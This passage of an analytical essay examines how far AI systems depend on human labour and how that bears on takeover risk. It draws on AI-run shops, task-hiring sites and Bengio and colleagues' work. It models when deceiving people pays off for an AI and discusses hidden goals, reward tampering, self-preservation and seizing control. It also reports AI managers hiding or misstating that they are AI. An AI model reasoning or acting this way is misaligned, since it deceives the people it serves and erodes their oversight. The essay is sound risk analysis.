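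Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots, perhaps wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks this arrangement could be technically possible a decade or more before AI could be fully self-sufficient, but that it would take tens of millions of people. He hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

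An AI that needs ten million workers needs one person in 800 to cooperate, while a thousand workers would be only one person in eight million. To stop an AI that needs only a thousand, almost everyone would have to refuse to work, unless the jobs required rare skills. Cotra considers needing only a small number of people the more important threshold for takeover risk, because those people might be willing to help or unable to refuse.

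### AI managers in a shop and a café

AI agents have started to hire and direct people, though mostly in experiments. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had an AI run a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the AI lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts.

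In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a debit card. Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. It also interviewed job applicants and didn't always tell them it was an AI. When one applicant said she couldn't see its face because its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

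Luna needed a company's backing to do all this. Andon Labs obtained the permits, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

After four months the shop had three employees and had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna, the AI manager, had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop each morning and stocks the shelves, said that Luna forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written.

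Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. Willison (2026) recounts that its AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The manager then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The manager also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

People in these businesses supplied memory and common sense as well as physical labour. Better models will probably rely on them less for memory and common sense, but somebody will still have to unlock the door and stock the shelves until robots can.

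These jobs are real and paid, but the shop is weak evidence of demand for human labour. Andon Labs says it wants to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have, while Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. The shop may serve both purposes, but the startup is covering its losses, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

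### Renting people by the task

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public postings on one day that month. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10.

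Only 99 of the postings (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. The true share of automated postings could be higher, because software can also use the ordinary website. But people can also use the software channels, so those 99 did not necessarily come from AI agents. One posting, from an account that may have belonged to an agent, was for an urgent delivery.

The postings offered 12,049 places and seem to have filled 295 of them, or about 2.4%. Mehta and Deshkumar describe 295 as the number of postings at least partly filled, but this contradicts their count of 168 still open. There were 50,953 applications, about 173 for every place filled. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no workers recorded.

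Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for hire on the site for two days at $5 an hour and earned nothing. No agent contacted him at first, so he applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but heard nothing back. An agent then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

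That delivery was itself publicity. More substantial demand may come from companies that need data about the physical world. On the website of Y Combinator, the startup programme it joined, RentAHuman mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and helping with an AI-managed laundromat. The company predicts that AI will create more human work, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. If the data helps robots learn physical jobs, some of that work will help to replace the people doing it.

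A better sign of lasting demand would be an agent that earned money from customers and kept using it to hire people. These cases don't show that yet, but they suggest that an AI with money would have little trouble finding people willing to do simple tasks, so it could get some human labour without the goodwill of humanity as a whole.

### People as a constraint

People can refuse to work for an AI, pass laws against what it does, take away its access to computers and bank accounts, or switch it off. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to predict whether they would do any of this. It would therefore value some information about people even if it cared nothing for their wishes, but it could use that information in ways that help or harm them.

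Suppose a project is worth 10 to an AI, and people will allow it with probability 0.6 if the AI proposes it openly. The expected value of proposing it is 6. If the AI gives up 2 of the 10 to meet people's objections, and this raises the probability to 0.9, the expected value is 7.2. If the AI could raise the probability to 0.8 just by explaining the project better, the expected value would be 8, so honest persuasion would be better than the compromise.

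The AI might also hide whatever people dislike about the project. Let d be the probability that they find out. If they do, the AI loses the project and also its future access to people's labour and computers, which is worth V to it. Deception beats the compromise when

10 × (1 − d) − V × d > 7.2

With V = 50, the AI gains by deceiving people only if the risk of discovery is below about 4.7%. With V = 5, the threshold rises to about 19%. An AI that depends heavily on people has more to lose if they catch it. As it came to need them less, it would take bigger risks, and people who wanted to keep it honest would have to get better at catching it.

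In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect that an AI whose goals conflict with people's would hide those goals if it were weaker than people. If it still needed human labour, it could gain power by secretly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people or companies to do tasks, or breaking into important infrastructure. They think an AI that depends on people could still act against them, though its dependence would affect which methods it could use.

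### When an AI influences the answers

An AI that persuades people can spoil them as a source of information. In the earlier example of a project that needed people's cooperation, a perfect answer was worth 3.2 at 60% confidence. Suppose the AI flatters or pressures people before asking. With probability m, people who would in fact resist the project now say yes. The value of the answer becomes

3.2 × (1 − m)

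If m is one half, the answer is worth 1.6, and a "yes" raises the AI's confidence only from 60% to 75%. If m is 1, everybody says yes, so the AI learns nothing from the answer, even if it knows exactly how much pressure it applied.

If persuasion changes what people will do as well as what they say, their agreement is a good predictor of their cooperation but poor evidence of what they would have wanted if the AI had left them alone. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to care about this difference, but an AI built to serve human preferences should care a great deal, unless its designers taught it to count any approval as success.

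Training creates the same problem when an AI can influence its own reward. Bengio and colleagues discuss reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that rewards it, and note that a leading developer has seen a model try this and fail. They argue that an AI that only wanted reward would do best to tamper, if it could, and then protect itself. People's opinions would then matter to it only if those people might interfere.

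An AI that only makes predictions can still affect what it predicts. An election forecast, for example, may change how people vote and make the predicted result more likely. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and suggest asking it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. An AI that wanted reliable feedback could also leave some people uninfluenced for comparison, though that would be difficult once it was advising most of the people they knew.

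### Whether cooperation would outlast dependence

Bengio and colleagues accept that people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that is useful to them but too weak to disempower them. But if the AI has a strong goal of preserving itself, they expect the deal to last only until the AI can take over. Deals between people or countries tend to hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace while each can destroy the other, but not if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other first.

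Bengio and colleagues compare AI with an invasive species. A predator would starve if it ate all its prey, but an invasive species may need nothing from the native species it competes with for a place in an ecosystem. They find this comparison more apt than one with a predator because companies design AI to do what people do. It fits the late stages of automation best, since the machines Lee describes, which do 99% of a job, still need the person who does the rest.

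The deal could also fail earlier than they suggest, because controlling people doesn't require being able to replace them. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Dependence would then protect humanity from extinction, but not from forced labour. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI expecting to be replaced by a newer version might even try to take over before it was confident of winning.

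Cooperation might last if people and AI systems became dependent on each other gradually, if many AI systems kept one another in check, or if courts or other institutions could enforce agreements between them. A slow transition would give people time to notice a dangerous AI and correct it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the transition could take decades, because the first AI systems able to develop technology without people might be wary of building successors they couldn't control, and might enforce a pause. One commenter finds this unlikely, since nobody knows whether an AI would be attached to its current values. An AI that was attached to them would help people slow development, though it might also fear that people would replace it.

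Gradual automation doesn't by itself preserve people's bargaining power. Each decision by a company to automate a job may be sensible, and the number of people an AI needs could still fall from tens of millions to a few thousand. Lee's last 1% would protect people well if it consisted of skilled jobs scattered around the world, but poorly if it consisted of jobs that anyone could do by following instructions through an earpiece.

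Competition between AI systems could help people who are too weak to defend themselves. If one system attacked them, the others might step in to stop it from growing too strong. But those systems would need a reason to restore people's rights afterwards instead of taking the attacker's place. Competition would also reward whichever system stopped waiting for people. Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every 15 months with people involved and every 12 months without them. After ten years, the industry that kept people would have grown by a factor of 256 and the fully automated one by a factor of 1,024, making it four times as large.

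Legal agreements last only while somebody can enforce them, and the same is true of the trade that Salib and Goldstein propose. Today, a worker at Andon Market can take Andon Labs to court, whatever Luna has promised. If AI systems owned the assets and ran the security forces, a court's decision would matter only if enough of those systems chose to obey it.

People could try to prolong this dependence. Even a very capable AI wouldn't be self-sufficient until it had taken over the physical work, or could do so quickly. Governments could agree to have humans keep doing some essential part of chip production. The agreement would have to cover every country, since a single country left out could supply the others. The work would also have to involve many people in many places, because an AI could bribe, threaten or deceive a handful of operators. By the arithmetic above, a country that broke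 such an agreement could gain a great deal within ten years.

AI systems might keep cooperating with people even after they no longer have to. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with no use for people would have no reason to exploit them, unlike farmers, whose animals suffer because they are useful. Training on human writing might also give an AI a slight concern for people, which the essay argues could be enough for it to give them good lives, though people would never regain control. One commenter adds that an AI in a hurry to expand might still put its immediate goals ahead of such a slight concern.
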